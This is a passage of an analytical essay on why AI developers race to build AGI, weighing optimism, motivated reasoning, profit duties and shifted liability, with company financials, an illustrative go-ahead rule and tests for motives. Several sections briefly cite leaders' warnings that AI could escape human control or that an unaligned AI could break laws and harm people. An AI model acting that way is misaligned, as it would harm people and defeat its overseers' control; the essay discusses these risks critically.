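# What drives the race to build AGI: optimism, motivated reasoning, profit duties and shifted liability

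## The claim and the companies it is about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, the term dates from 1997 and was first used to contrast AGI with "expert systems", programs that worked only in very narrow fields. Definitions still differ. OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on rivalry between states, uses the most competent humans in every cognitive domain as its standard.

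The companies that train the most capable general AI models, usually called developers, include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of the people who run them have said in public that AGI could end in catastrophe. Critics have an explanation for why they build it anyway, and it has four parts:

1. Developers are uncritically optimistic. They treat the benefits of AGI, such as cured diseases and rapid growth, as close to assured.
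2. They engage in motivated reasoning about the dangers: they reach the conclusion they want by searching for and weighing evidence selectively, usually without noticing.
3. They have to make a profit. Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act loyally and carefully for the corporation and its shareholders, and investors expect a return on top of that.
4. They can leave the cost of harm to others. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on an activity and profit from it. Liability externalisation means arranging or leaving matters so that others bear the losses a developer causes.

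### Warning and building

In May 2023 more than 350 executives and engineers signed a statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from A.I." should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas. In the prospectus for its November 2026 share offering, Anthropic told investors that AI might help to cure cancer, but could also lead to new bioweapons and develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control" (Mint, *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that one of the company's researchers had quit two months earlier, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives". A coalition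 of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic, alleging that it and other developers knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

Some sceptics regard warnings from Amodei and others, at least those about job losses, as marketing stunts, according to *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. The AI researcher David Krueger rejected the public-relations theory in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, reproduced on openparliament.ca. He called it "demonstrably false" because the worry about extinction is decades older than OpenAI or Anthropic. He thinks AI executives are a few years away from building something that scares them and would like someone to defuse the race, but generally don't believe that anyone can.

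The worry predates the companies, so they didn't invent it, but that doesn't show that any particular executive shares it. The share offering is a somewhat better test, because if talk of doom were a sales pitch, it should be most prominent in the document that sells the shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of that document, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, mostly as an ordinary engineering matter. This is modest evidence against the marketing theory, since lawyers' caution could produce the same pattern.

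Amodei sees no contradiction. On the day of the listing, he said that he and his co-founders started Anthropic because they believed the most powerful technology of the time "should be built for the benefit of humankind". He recalled his father, who died of a disease that later became curable, and listed misuse, economic disruption and loss of control among the dangers. He also promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, and not to give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

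Some critics of the race accept much of how the companies describe themselves. Max Tegmark, a prominent AI safety campaigner, told the Journal that the heads of the companies are "well-meaning business leaders" trapped in a race to the bottom. He and Krueger attribute the problem mainly to the situation between the companies. Under the four-part claim, much of it comes from within the companies, from what their leaders believe and whom they answer to.

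### The developers

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points out in *Keep the Future Human* that four of the five companies set out to build AGI from the start. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, and he argues in the essay for stopping short of AGI.

Hassabis and two colleagues founded DeepMind, the oldest of the four, in London in 2010 with the mission "to solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". Google bought it in 2014. Now called Google DeepMind, it is part of Alphabet, Google's publicly traded parent company.

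Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit, and its charter commits it to AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Its business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. The original nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, controls the corporation, and Microsoft holds a large stake in it. OpenAI hopes to list its shares in 2027.

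Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic with five others in 2021. It is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states its purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The public has been able to buy its shares since 19 November 2026 but cannot buy control, because the founders hold 50.1% of the general vote and a trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Amazon and Google each own a stake worth more than $100 billion, so Google has a large holding in one of DeepMind's closest rivals.

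Musk founded xAI in 2023, eight years after he helped start OpenAI. xAI now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket company, which went public in June 2026.

Meta is the exception because it was not founded to build AGI. Mark Zuckerberg started it as Facebook in 2004 and has since made AGI a declared goal. The company is now publicly listed, but he still controls most of the votes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) puts Meta's planned AI spending for 2025 at up to $72 billion.

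Anthropic and OpenAI sell little besides AI, so their accounts show the money involved most clearly. The Anthropic figures below come from its amended filing, as reported in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The OpenAI figures come from Wall Street Journal reporting, in Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, and in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

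| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | about $10.9 billion |
| Cash and similar holdings, end of September | $131.8 billion | more than $130 billion |
| Future commitments, mostly for computing | about $895 billion | about $750 billion |
| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion at the offer price | $1.25 trillion |

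Anthropic's revenue grew from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026. The two companies' commitments to suppliers are better evidence about motive. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, Anthropic's commitments would equal about thirteen years of revenue and OpenAI's about nineteen. Of Anthropic's total, $69.8 billion falls due within twelve months, slightly more than a year's revenue at that rate. Both companies can keep these promises only if they continue to grow or raise money. Growth is not guaranteed. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before. By the end of November the figure had barely changed.

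### Who argues what

The longest list of causes appears in a short passage of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which mostly proposes a safer kind of AI that explains the world without acting in it. Yoshua Bengio is one of the most cited researchers in the field. The passage covers why companies and countries are hurrying to build superintelligent agents, meaning AI systems that are more capable than people and pursue goals on their own. Bengio and his co-authors name the profit incentive first. Private capital now pays for most AI research and development, and they cite an estimate of $10 quadrillion for the present value of human-level AI, which would justify far more investment than anyone has made so far. They name national security second, since states want a military advantage over their adversaries.

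They also give psychological explanations. Some people judge by intuition alone that the risks are insignificant compared with the benefits. Others may be blind to the risks because they have a financial interest, want power, or want to think they are doing the right thing. Certain groups want to speed everything up in pursuit of utopian ideals, and a few individuals would even like more intelligent machines to replace humanity. That covers optimism, motivated reasoning and profit, but profit appears as an incentive rather than a legal duty, and liability is not mentioned.

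The psychological part has little support. Bengio and colleagues say only that motivated reasoning "may also be at play", and they base this on a 1990 paper by the psychologist Ziva Kunda about people in general. They offer no evidence about the people who run AI companies.

Aguirre, by contrast, separates what companies and governments say from what he thinks motivates them. He grants that companies are honest about two motives, productivity for society and profit for themselves, but says they avoid admitting in public that AGI, unlike lesser AI, could replace workers one for one. In support, he argues that a customer won't pay thousands of dollars a year for a productivity tool but will pay that much to replace an employee, and that labour costs make up a large part of a world economy of roughly $100 trillion. Governments speak of economic and scientific leadership, but he believes their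 military and intelligence officials mostly ask how to get AGI first. He sees a desire for power beneath all these motives, with each competitor convinced that it would be the best steward.

For his claim about replacing workers, Aguirre can point to OpenAI's own definition of AGI, a start-up investor's public call for companies that automate jobs entirely, and private conversations he says he has had. Later evidence also supports this claim. According to Mint, Anthropic's prospectus implies a market of about $40 trillion, a figure the company reached by estimating the economic value of knowledge workers' labor worldwide in 2025. The estimate isn't a plan to make anyone redundant, but it does measure the market by the value of human work. Aguirre's claim about power is harder to check, because a company that sincerely believes itself a responsible steward would say much the same things as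 one that wants control.

Aguirre's essay proposes strict liability as a remedy, so that developers of the most dangerous systems would pay for harm however careful they had been. The proposal makes most sense if developers now expect to avoid paying for some of the harm they cause, yet he doesn't list that among the forces behind the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the connection explicit in a mathematical model. Under some conditions, competing firms invest and deploy as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by it, and a large enough private liability removes those conditions. Because this result is derived from assumed payoffs, it shows how liability could affect the race but not how large the effect is.

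The idea of a profit duty comes most directly from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility*, he said companies have a "fiducial duty to try and maximize the profits for shareholders" and no comparable legal duty not to wipe out humanity. He was referring to listed companies and qualified the claim with "as I understand it". He instead told Fortune (2025) that short-term profits drive the research "for the owners of the companies". If owners want the profits anyway, a law that obliges directors to seek them may change very little. The legal claim also needs adjusting for Anthropic and OpenAI, because public benefit corporations have to weigh other interests too.

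Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres have developed the fullest theory of how optimism drives the race to build AGI, and Torres summarises it in *TESCREAL*. They trace the race to a family of movements, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, that took shape from the early 1990s and became influential in Silicon Valley from about 2015. In their view, the founders were pursuing a utopia.

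None of these critics combines all four factors. The claim is assembled from several people's arguments, so one part can be wrong even if the others are right. Each critic argues for a different selection of factors, so none has shown that the four together are enough to explain the race, or which of them matters most. Other lists overlap with this one only slightly. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* gives four reasons, of which only profit is on this list. The others are technical feasibility, scientific curiosity and competition.

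### Three readings

*Against racing to AGI* uses "race" to mean investing heavily and giving safety a lower priority in order to be first. That definition assumes that developers neglect safety, which is part of what the critics have to show. A more neutral definition is a situation in which each developer goes faster than it would choose to if the others went slower. A factor then drives the race only if removing it would make development slower or more careful.

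The claim could be about why the race began, why it continues, or why it is less careful than it could be. Gebru and Torres are mostly concerned with why it began. Optimism is a plausible explanation for that. Profit is a weaker one, because according to Aguirre, curiosity drove most AI research until around 2020, when large companies took charge of it.

Money and competition are the obvious possible reasons why nobody stops. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic tells investors in its filing that it will lose to its competitors unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, and that it won't slow down alone.

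Motivated reasoning makes the risk of AGI look smaller than it is, and escaped liability makes that risk cheaper for developers to take. Both therefore mainly affect how much care a developer takes, and neither gives anyone a reason to want AGI. Someone could accept both as causes and still think that removing them would lead to more testing but hardly any delay. Bengio and colleagues write that many actors are racing and that they give the risks too little consideration, as though one list of causes explained both.

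Even within one company, the reasons for building AGI can change over time. OpenAI started as a nonprofit with no shareholders, so a duty to shareholders cannot explain why it began. Eleven years later, its revenue for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own outlook, a stock market listing was ahead, and investors were growing nervous. Those pressures could well help explain why it continues.

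## How to tell whether a motive drives the race

In *Explaining Social Behavior*, the social theorist Jon Elster warns against inferring people's motives from what they would gain by an action. A person's interests and the results of an action can both suggest a motive, he writes, but neither should be presumed to reveal it. The behaviour itself can't be the evidence either, because it is what needs explaining. Distrust makes this mistake tempting when judging AI companies, and few people really trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026).

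### A rule for going ahead

Suppose a developer has to choose between going ahead with a more powerful system and waiting. It goes ahead if

pV > qsH

- p is its chance of winning the race.
- V is the private prize, meaning what winning is worth to the developer.
- q is the probability of catastrophe that its going ahead adds.
- H is the total harm of the catastrophe, to everyone.
- s is the share of that harm that counts in its decision: what it would have to pay, plus what it cares about anyway.

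The rule is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. In the starting case, p is 0.2, V is $2 trillion, q is 0.01, H is $100 trillion and s is 1, which means the developer counts all the harm as its own. The table starts from that case and changes one term at a time.

| Change | pV | qsH | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.4 trillion | $1 trillion | Waits |
| Optimism: V = $10 trillion | $2 trillion | $1 trillion | Goes ahead |
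| Motivated reasoning: it believes q = 0.002 | $0.4 trillion | $0.2 trillion | Goes ahead |
| Profit duty and shifted liability: s = 0.01 | $0.4 trillion | $0.01 trillion | Goes ahead |
| Competition: q = 0.001, because rivals would do it anyway | $0.4 trillion | $0.1 trillion | Goes ahead |

Someone who sees only that the developer went ahead can't tell which change caused it. Smaller changes from the starting case would also be enough. The developer goes ahead once V passes $5 trillion, once it believes q is below 0.004, or once s drops below 0.4. The threshold for s means that a company could count more than a third of the harm to strangers as its own and still go ahead.

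None of these changes has to involve a mistake. The prize may really be worth $10 trillion, and the added risk may really be 0.002. Optimism is uncritical, and reasoning motivated, only if the developer arrived at its number in the wrong way, and we can't tell that from the number alone. The profit duty and shifted liability are also hard to tell apart, because both lower s. Weak liability reduces what the company would pay, and a duty to shareholders might keep directors from considering any harm the company wouldn't pay for.

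When several factors operate together, they can hide one another's effects. Suppose the developer believes both that V is $10 trillion and that q is 0.002. If it corrects only its optimism, it still goes ahead, because its expected gain of $0.4 trillion exceeds its expected loss of $0.2 trillion. If it corrects only its view of the danger, it also goes ahead, because $2 trillion exceeds $1 trillion. It waits only if it corrects both. Neither belief counts as a driver by itself, although either would be enough to make the developer go ahead. If the critics are right that four factors operate at once, removing one of them may change nothing.

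### Limits of the rule

H is the weakest part of the rule, because it puts a price on extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' opinions, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses as examples of a catastrophic outcome. If those two thresholds were equivalent, a death would cost $100,000 and the deaths of eight billion people $800 trillion. The study doesn't propose that exchange rate, but any common scale needs one. With H at $800 trillion, only the cut in s, out of the four changes, would still make the developer go ahead. Extinction would also rule out all future generations, and some people would refuse to set any price on it.

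The rule also assumes that people have settled probabilities and values. Elster describes experiments in which they don't. Researchers asked people whether they would buy various goods at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Stated probabilities shift similarly with the number an interviewer starts from. An executive who gives one figure for the risk of extinction in March and another in June may lack a settled estimate rather than be hiding one.

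Real developers also choose how fast to go and how much to test, but the rule allows only a yes or no. It ignores the possibility that a company that waits could lose its investors or its lead. It also leaves out how rivals respond, which formal models of racing include. Finally, it treats a company as a single decision-maker, although founders, staff and shareholders may disagree about every term in the rule.

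### Evidence that separates the explanations

Evidence is most useful when it bears on only one term of the rule. Timing can provide such evidence, because an incentive can't produce a belief that someone held before the incentive existed. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) uses timing to argue against the theory that the companies' warnings are marketing. In October 2013, when Dario Amodei didn't work in technology, he debated AI risk strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the subject. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, Amodei said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would slide, and hoped that organisations could cooperate.

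So Amodei didn't get his worry from owning part of Anthropic. But a critic who suspects motivated reasoning will care more about his belief that it is better that his own company build AGI than stay out. Evidence that he was alarmed early doesn't show when or why he came to believe that.

Another approach is to compare people with different financial stakes. If money biases people's view of the danger, those with a large stake in an AI developer should see less danger than similar people with none. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Only about a tenth of the people contacted replied, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník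 velkých AI laboratoří*, so worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. The survey is still good evidence that the worry is common among people with no shares to promote. It is weaker evidence about motivated reasoning, because testing for that would require asking company staff and outsiders the same question.

SMARTmania also describes interviews by the nonprofit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of the leading labs. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at at least 10%, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50%. So working at a developer doesn't make everyone complacent. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and many came from safety teams, so the interviews don't show what most employees think.

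A proper comparison would still have to account for people choosing their employers, since a company may attract optimists without making anyone more optimistic. People also differ in what they have read. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 experts, grouped into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals, on what they believed about the risk and how well they knew safety research. Without the question about familiarity, a gap in knowledge between industry and academia could easily be mistaken for an effect of money.

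Watching what happens when one factor changes would be better still. Elster gives an example from occupied France, where it might not be safe to doubt a German victory aloud. The proportion of high school students choosing German as a foreign language doubled between 1939 and 1942, then fell rapidly. For the AI race, the change to look for depends on which driver is suspected.

| Suspected driver | Change to look for | Result that would count against it |
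|---|---|---|
| Optimism | Leaders lower their estimate of what AGI is worth | They spend and build as before |
| Motivated reasoning | Someone gains or gives up a stake in a developer | Their estimate of the danger stays the same |
| Profit duty | A developer changes its legal form or its owners | Its speed and care stay the same |
| Shifted liability | Courts or lawmakers make developers pay for more of the harm | Developers' speed and care stay the same |
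| Competition | A leading rival slows down | The others keep their pace |

Changes rarely come one at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of crediting a fall in unemployment to a tax cut two quarters earlier, when new machinery or foreign demand could be the cause. If a developer tested its models less after listing its shares, the cause might be the listing or a rival's launch in the same month. Comparing it with a developer that faced the same rival but didn't list could help separate the two explanations.

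The remaining kind of evidence is whether people act against their own interest. Elster asks whether they act on the motives they profess, even at their own expense. In 1996 kidnappers in Costa Rica demanded $1 million, along with job guarantees, lower food prices, a higher minimum wage and the release of prisoners. When offered $200,000, they dropped the political demands, and the authorities concluded that their motive had been money from the start.

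Individuals have made the clearest sacrifices in the AI industry. According to Alexander, Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a non-disparagement clause when he left OpenAI in 2024, even though this could have cost him $2 million in equity. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably gave up millions. This is strong evidence that both men believed what they said, but it reveals little about the colleagues who stayed. Nanda says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks. He may well mean it, but someone motivated mainly by the salary would also stay.

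An act is evidence of sincerity only if an insincere person would be unlikely to do it. French aristocrats who fled to London during the Revolution rented rooms by the week to show that they were ready to be called home. As Elster points out, both sincere royalists and doubters had reason to do this. Pauses by companies raise the same difficulty. When the Associated Press examined what AI companies gain from their warnings, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). The Hebrew-language ynet commentary *עמק הסיליקון גילה שה-AI מסוכן. בדיוק בזמן שנגמר לו הכסף* argues that a slowdown helps the companies with investors, because they can present missed targets and enormous costs as responsible caution. Judging whether a pause was a sacrifice therefore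 requires an estimate of what the company would have gained without it.

Elster accepts that each method can fail. He thinks that together they can support reasonably certain conclusions, partly because it is hard to fake a motive consistently across many situations.

### Mistakes about motives

Even if the evidence showed that an executive puts q at 0.002 because he wants it to be low, his estimate could still be right. Rejecting it for that reason would be the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a belief is true by where it came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a closely related mistake with industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law. The studies serve the industrialists' interests but may still be sound.

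The philosopher Kevin Klement (2002) explains in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that the origin of a belief sometimes matters. A belief is probably true if it came from a reliable process, such as seeing something nearby in daylight. To show in the same way that a belief is false, one would need a process that is wrong much more often than right. Klement sees little reason to think that wishful thinking is that bad. It is merely unreliable, so the executive's estimate stops counting as evidence, and q is whatever the other evidence suggests. Admirable motives don't show that a belief is true either. A politician who loses donations by taking a stand on gun control may be brave and mistaken, and so may a researcher who gives up a fortune.

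Klement discusses beliefs that are either true or false, and estimates are slightly different. If independent evidence shows that wishful thinking lowered the executive's estimate of the risk, his unbiased estimate would have been higher, though nobody can say by how much. A financial stake alone doesn't show that this happened, because it only shows that he had a reason to be biased.

Quotations are another common source of error, because speakers choose their words for an audience. Elster notes that societies rank motives, so people claim noble ones and accuse their opponents of base ones. In the French wars of religion, each side said it was fighting for its faith and the other for power. Remarks that sound greedy can also be insincere. Miller (2001) proposes in *The norm of self-interest* that a norm in Western cultures leads people to act and speak as though they care more about material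 gain than they do. An executive could therefore exaggerate his altruism to the public and his interest in money to investors.

Private remarks are usually better evidence of motive than press releases. Alexander repeats an account from the New Yorker about Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley showed executives how the company might avert an arms race. He recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" But this is one participant's memory of a disagreement, and a person can want money and victory for their own sake or because he thinks the mission depends on them.

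Some accusations explain nothing because they fit whatever happens. In *Science*, a lecture on what makes a theory scientific, the philosopher Karl Popper (1957) made this complaint about the psychologist Alfred Adler, who explained behaviour by feelings of inferiority. Adler could say that a man who pushes a child into the water to drown it needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, and that a man who dies trying to save the child needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Popper thought the theory was weak because it always fitted, which was what impressed Adler's admirers. He argued that a theory gains support only from predictions that could have failed, such as Einstein's prediction that the sun would bend starlight.

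Commentators on AI often use profit the way Adler used inferiority. They say companies race for profit, and many explain the companies' warnings by profit too. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic ramp up AI warnings as competition heats up* quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, who said that talk of a slowdown looked to him like "pre-IPO marketing". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, accused Anthropic of seeking regulation to sideline competitors. Either of them could be right. But if profit explains racing, warning, asking for regulation and pausing equally well, none of these is evidence that profit is the motive.

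Accusations like these become useful once they are specific enough to be proved wrong. If Anthropic wants regulation to keep competitors out, it should favour rules that mostly burden smaller companies and resist rules that mostly burden itself. If talk of slowing down is marketing for a share offering, it should fade after the offering. Developers' own explanations should be tested the same way. A company that says it moves fast because someone responsible has to lead, and pauses because it is responsible, should be able to say in advance what would make it stop.

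## Optimism about what AGI will bring

In the rule for going ahead, optimism can raise V, the value of the prize, or lower q, the added probability of catastrophe. An optimist about AGI may believe that the benefits will be large, that they will come soon, or that people can manage the dangers, and can hold any of these beliefs without the others. These beliefs are naive if the optimist ignores known risks, assumes without argument that AGI will turn out like earlier technologies, or keeps making forecasts that fail.

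### The promises

Amodei makes the most detailed promise in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay. He asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", a term he prefers to AGI. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for weeks, with millions of copies running at ten to a hundred times human speed.

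Amodei thinks that biology produces about one major discovery a year, often a new tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries account for more than half of the field's progress. A tiny number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, and often years later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes in general. Amodei infers that biology is short of talent more than money, and that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. That would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because cells, animals and patients take time to respond.

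In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei expects powerful AI to eliminate most cancer, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to 150 years. He is less sure about economics. He calls growth of 20% a year in poor countries a "dream scenario" that won't happen by default. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy or peace.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), a critical study of how the industry talks about the future, collects shorter statements from other leaders. Altman has written that the price of many goods "will eventually fall dramatically". Hassabis expects AGI to cure terrible diseases, lengthen lives and find new sources of energy, after which people will "travel to the stars and colonize the galaxy". Altman has also said that the world might go on mostly as before after AGI, only growing faster, which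 is hard to reconcile with the other predictions.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in 2023. Belsunces Gonçalves reads it as expressing the view that digital technology inherently leads to freedom and progress and that democratic governments stand in the way. If that reading is fair, the manifesto is a much better example of generalising from past technologies than Amodei's essay, which discusses field by field what might hold AI back.

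In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei still named biomedicine as the likely source of AI's biggest humanitarian benefits. But he now warned that rapid growth could come with extreme inequality, and he worried that regulators would be too slow to approve new drugs.

### Checking them

Amodei gives reasons for his optimism, and readers can check some of them. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and suggests that a total reduction of 95% or more is possible. At 2% a year, the rate would fall by 64% in fifty years and 87% in a hundred, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. So speeding up a century of progress at the present rate wouldn't be enough, and AI would also have to improve on the trend.

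The argument about lifespan is weaker. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, and Amodei says another doubling, to about 150, would be "on trend". He concedes that much of the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mostly in childhood. Preventing those deaths lets more people reach 80, but reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Some drugs already extend the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50%, which is better evidence, though results in rats often don't hold in people.

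AI's achievements so far are real but much smaller than the predicted ones. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, won its creators a Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei says AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies, four years after they could barely write a coherent line. Both help researchers and programmers do more, but neither shows that people are healthier or richer. New drugs also take time to reach patients. According to Amodei, a drug candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through American or European regulation. A drug that entered the process in 2026 would normally reach patients in 2033 or 2034, so the lack of AI-designed cures today is weak evidence against his optimism, though it doesn't support it either.

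The AI Now Institute quotes a demanding economic test from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive: "the world growing at 10 percent". American growth per person has averaged about 2% a year for 150 years. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 0.04% of world output over the same months, based on Aguirre's figure for the world economy. Revenue is only a rough guide to benefit, since customers may gain far more than they pay or may be paying for gains that never come. Even so, the business is growing fast but is still very far from transforming the economy.

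Critics often say that the predicted dates for AGI keep slipping. Belsunces Gonçalves lists several forecasts and argues that such shifts often reflect funding cycles and competition. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. In September 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. A month later Amodei said powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In June 2025 Hassabis said AGI would begin to happen in 2030.

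But these forecasts come mostly from different people and concern somewhat different things. The clearest sign of failure would be one person repeatedly postponing their date. Legg's date hasn't passed, and he gave it three years before Google bought his company. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that powerful AI was likely if AI kept improving with more computing power for another year or two. That points to 2027 or 2028, slightly later than the earliest date he had allowed for. So the record doesn't yet show naive forecasting, although it doesn't show much skill either.

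The AI Now Institute reports that in a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, published in March 2025, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The researchers answered before most of the systems now in use existed, and some may have changed their minds. Their doubts are also about whether AGI will come soon, which leaves open how much good it would do.

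### Promises and capital

Another explanation, from critics of the industry, is that the promises bring in money. Belsunces Gonçalves uses the term "deep hype" for promises to transform civilisation at an undefined future time. People can soon try an ordinary hyped product and be disappointed, but almost nobody can check deep hype, so it lasts longer. There is no agreement on what AGI is, what people would use it for, when it will arrive or how it would make a profit, and each open question leaves investors room to hope.

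This kind of promise suits venture capital, which funds unprofitable companies in the hope that a few will grow enormously. According to the study, venture capitalists openly encourage founders to overpromise. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion, partly for the explicit purpose of funding AGI research. It was then the largest private funding round by a technology start-up.

The AI Now Institute argues that presenting AGI as always close keeps money flowing into data centres and makes AI's present harms look acceptable. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who dismissed AI's damage to the climate by arguing that people are badly organised to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. The institute also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, a Reagan-era programme that spent a billion dollars of public money on broad advances in AI and failed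 to meet its own goals. Fear of Japanese dominance helped justify the programme, much as fear of China helps justify spending now.

This theory is convincing about what the promises do, but using it to explain why people make them risks the error Elster warns about, which is inferring motives from gains. Parts of the theory also fit almost any forecast, because a near date can be explained as creating urgency and a distant one as avoiding accountability. Amodei's essay is a partial exception. The five to ten years in his forecast begin only when powerful AI arrives, so no event can prove him wrong yet, but he describes the system concretely enough that people could probably tell when it had arrived.

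Investors' optimism about AGI could drive the race even if the laboratories' leaders had lost theirs, because the laboratories can go ahead only if someone pays for the computing. The leaders' sincerity may therefore matter less than critics suppose. If investors came to think AGI was worth a tenth of what they now expect, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to meet their commitments to suppliers, however hopeful their founders remained.

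### What the leaders say about risk

Developers often talk about disaster, which is the most obvious objection to calling them naive. When OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, it said the potential benefit of human-level AI to society was hard to fathom and the potential damage "equally hard to imagine". In January 2023 Altman described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". That October, Amodei put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilisation at 10% to 25%.

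Amodei's warnings have since become more specific. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in a January 2026 essay he criticised the "doomerism" of 2023 and 2024 for sounding like religion or science fiction, but wrote that the world was now "considerably closer to real danger". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control data centres, have the most expertise and may influence hundreds of millions of users. In June he said the risks were "clearly here". He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had exposed serious dangers to cybersecurity, and expected biological risks and then loss of control to follow, perhaps soon.

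Quartz read the January essay as both a threat assessment and a positioning statement, and the AI Now Institute holds a version of the theory that warnings of extinction are marketing. But someone who believes a technology could transform medicine has good reason to think it could also transform warfare, so it is at least consistent to say both.

The leaders acknowledge the risks, so "uncritical" is the wrong word for what they say about them. But the belief that people can manage those risks has much less support. *Machines of Loving Grace* is explicitly about what the world might look like "if everything goes right". Amodei writes there that an aligned AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people, and that with an unaligned one "we're back to talking about risks". It is sensible for an essay to treat the benefits and risks separately, but a company deciding whether to build the system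 can't, because it gets the benefits only if it keeps control. Describing the benefits in detail and listing the dangers frankly doesn't show that anyone can keep control.

### How much risk could the benefits justify?

If the leaders mean what they say, could it be reasonable to go ahead with a 10% chance of catastrophe? Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth, became interested in this problem while watching people such as Altman grapple with it. He told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that AI could matter more than electricity and be more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

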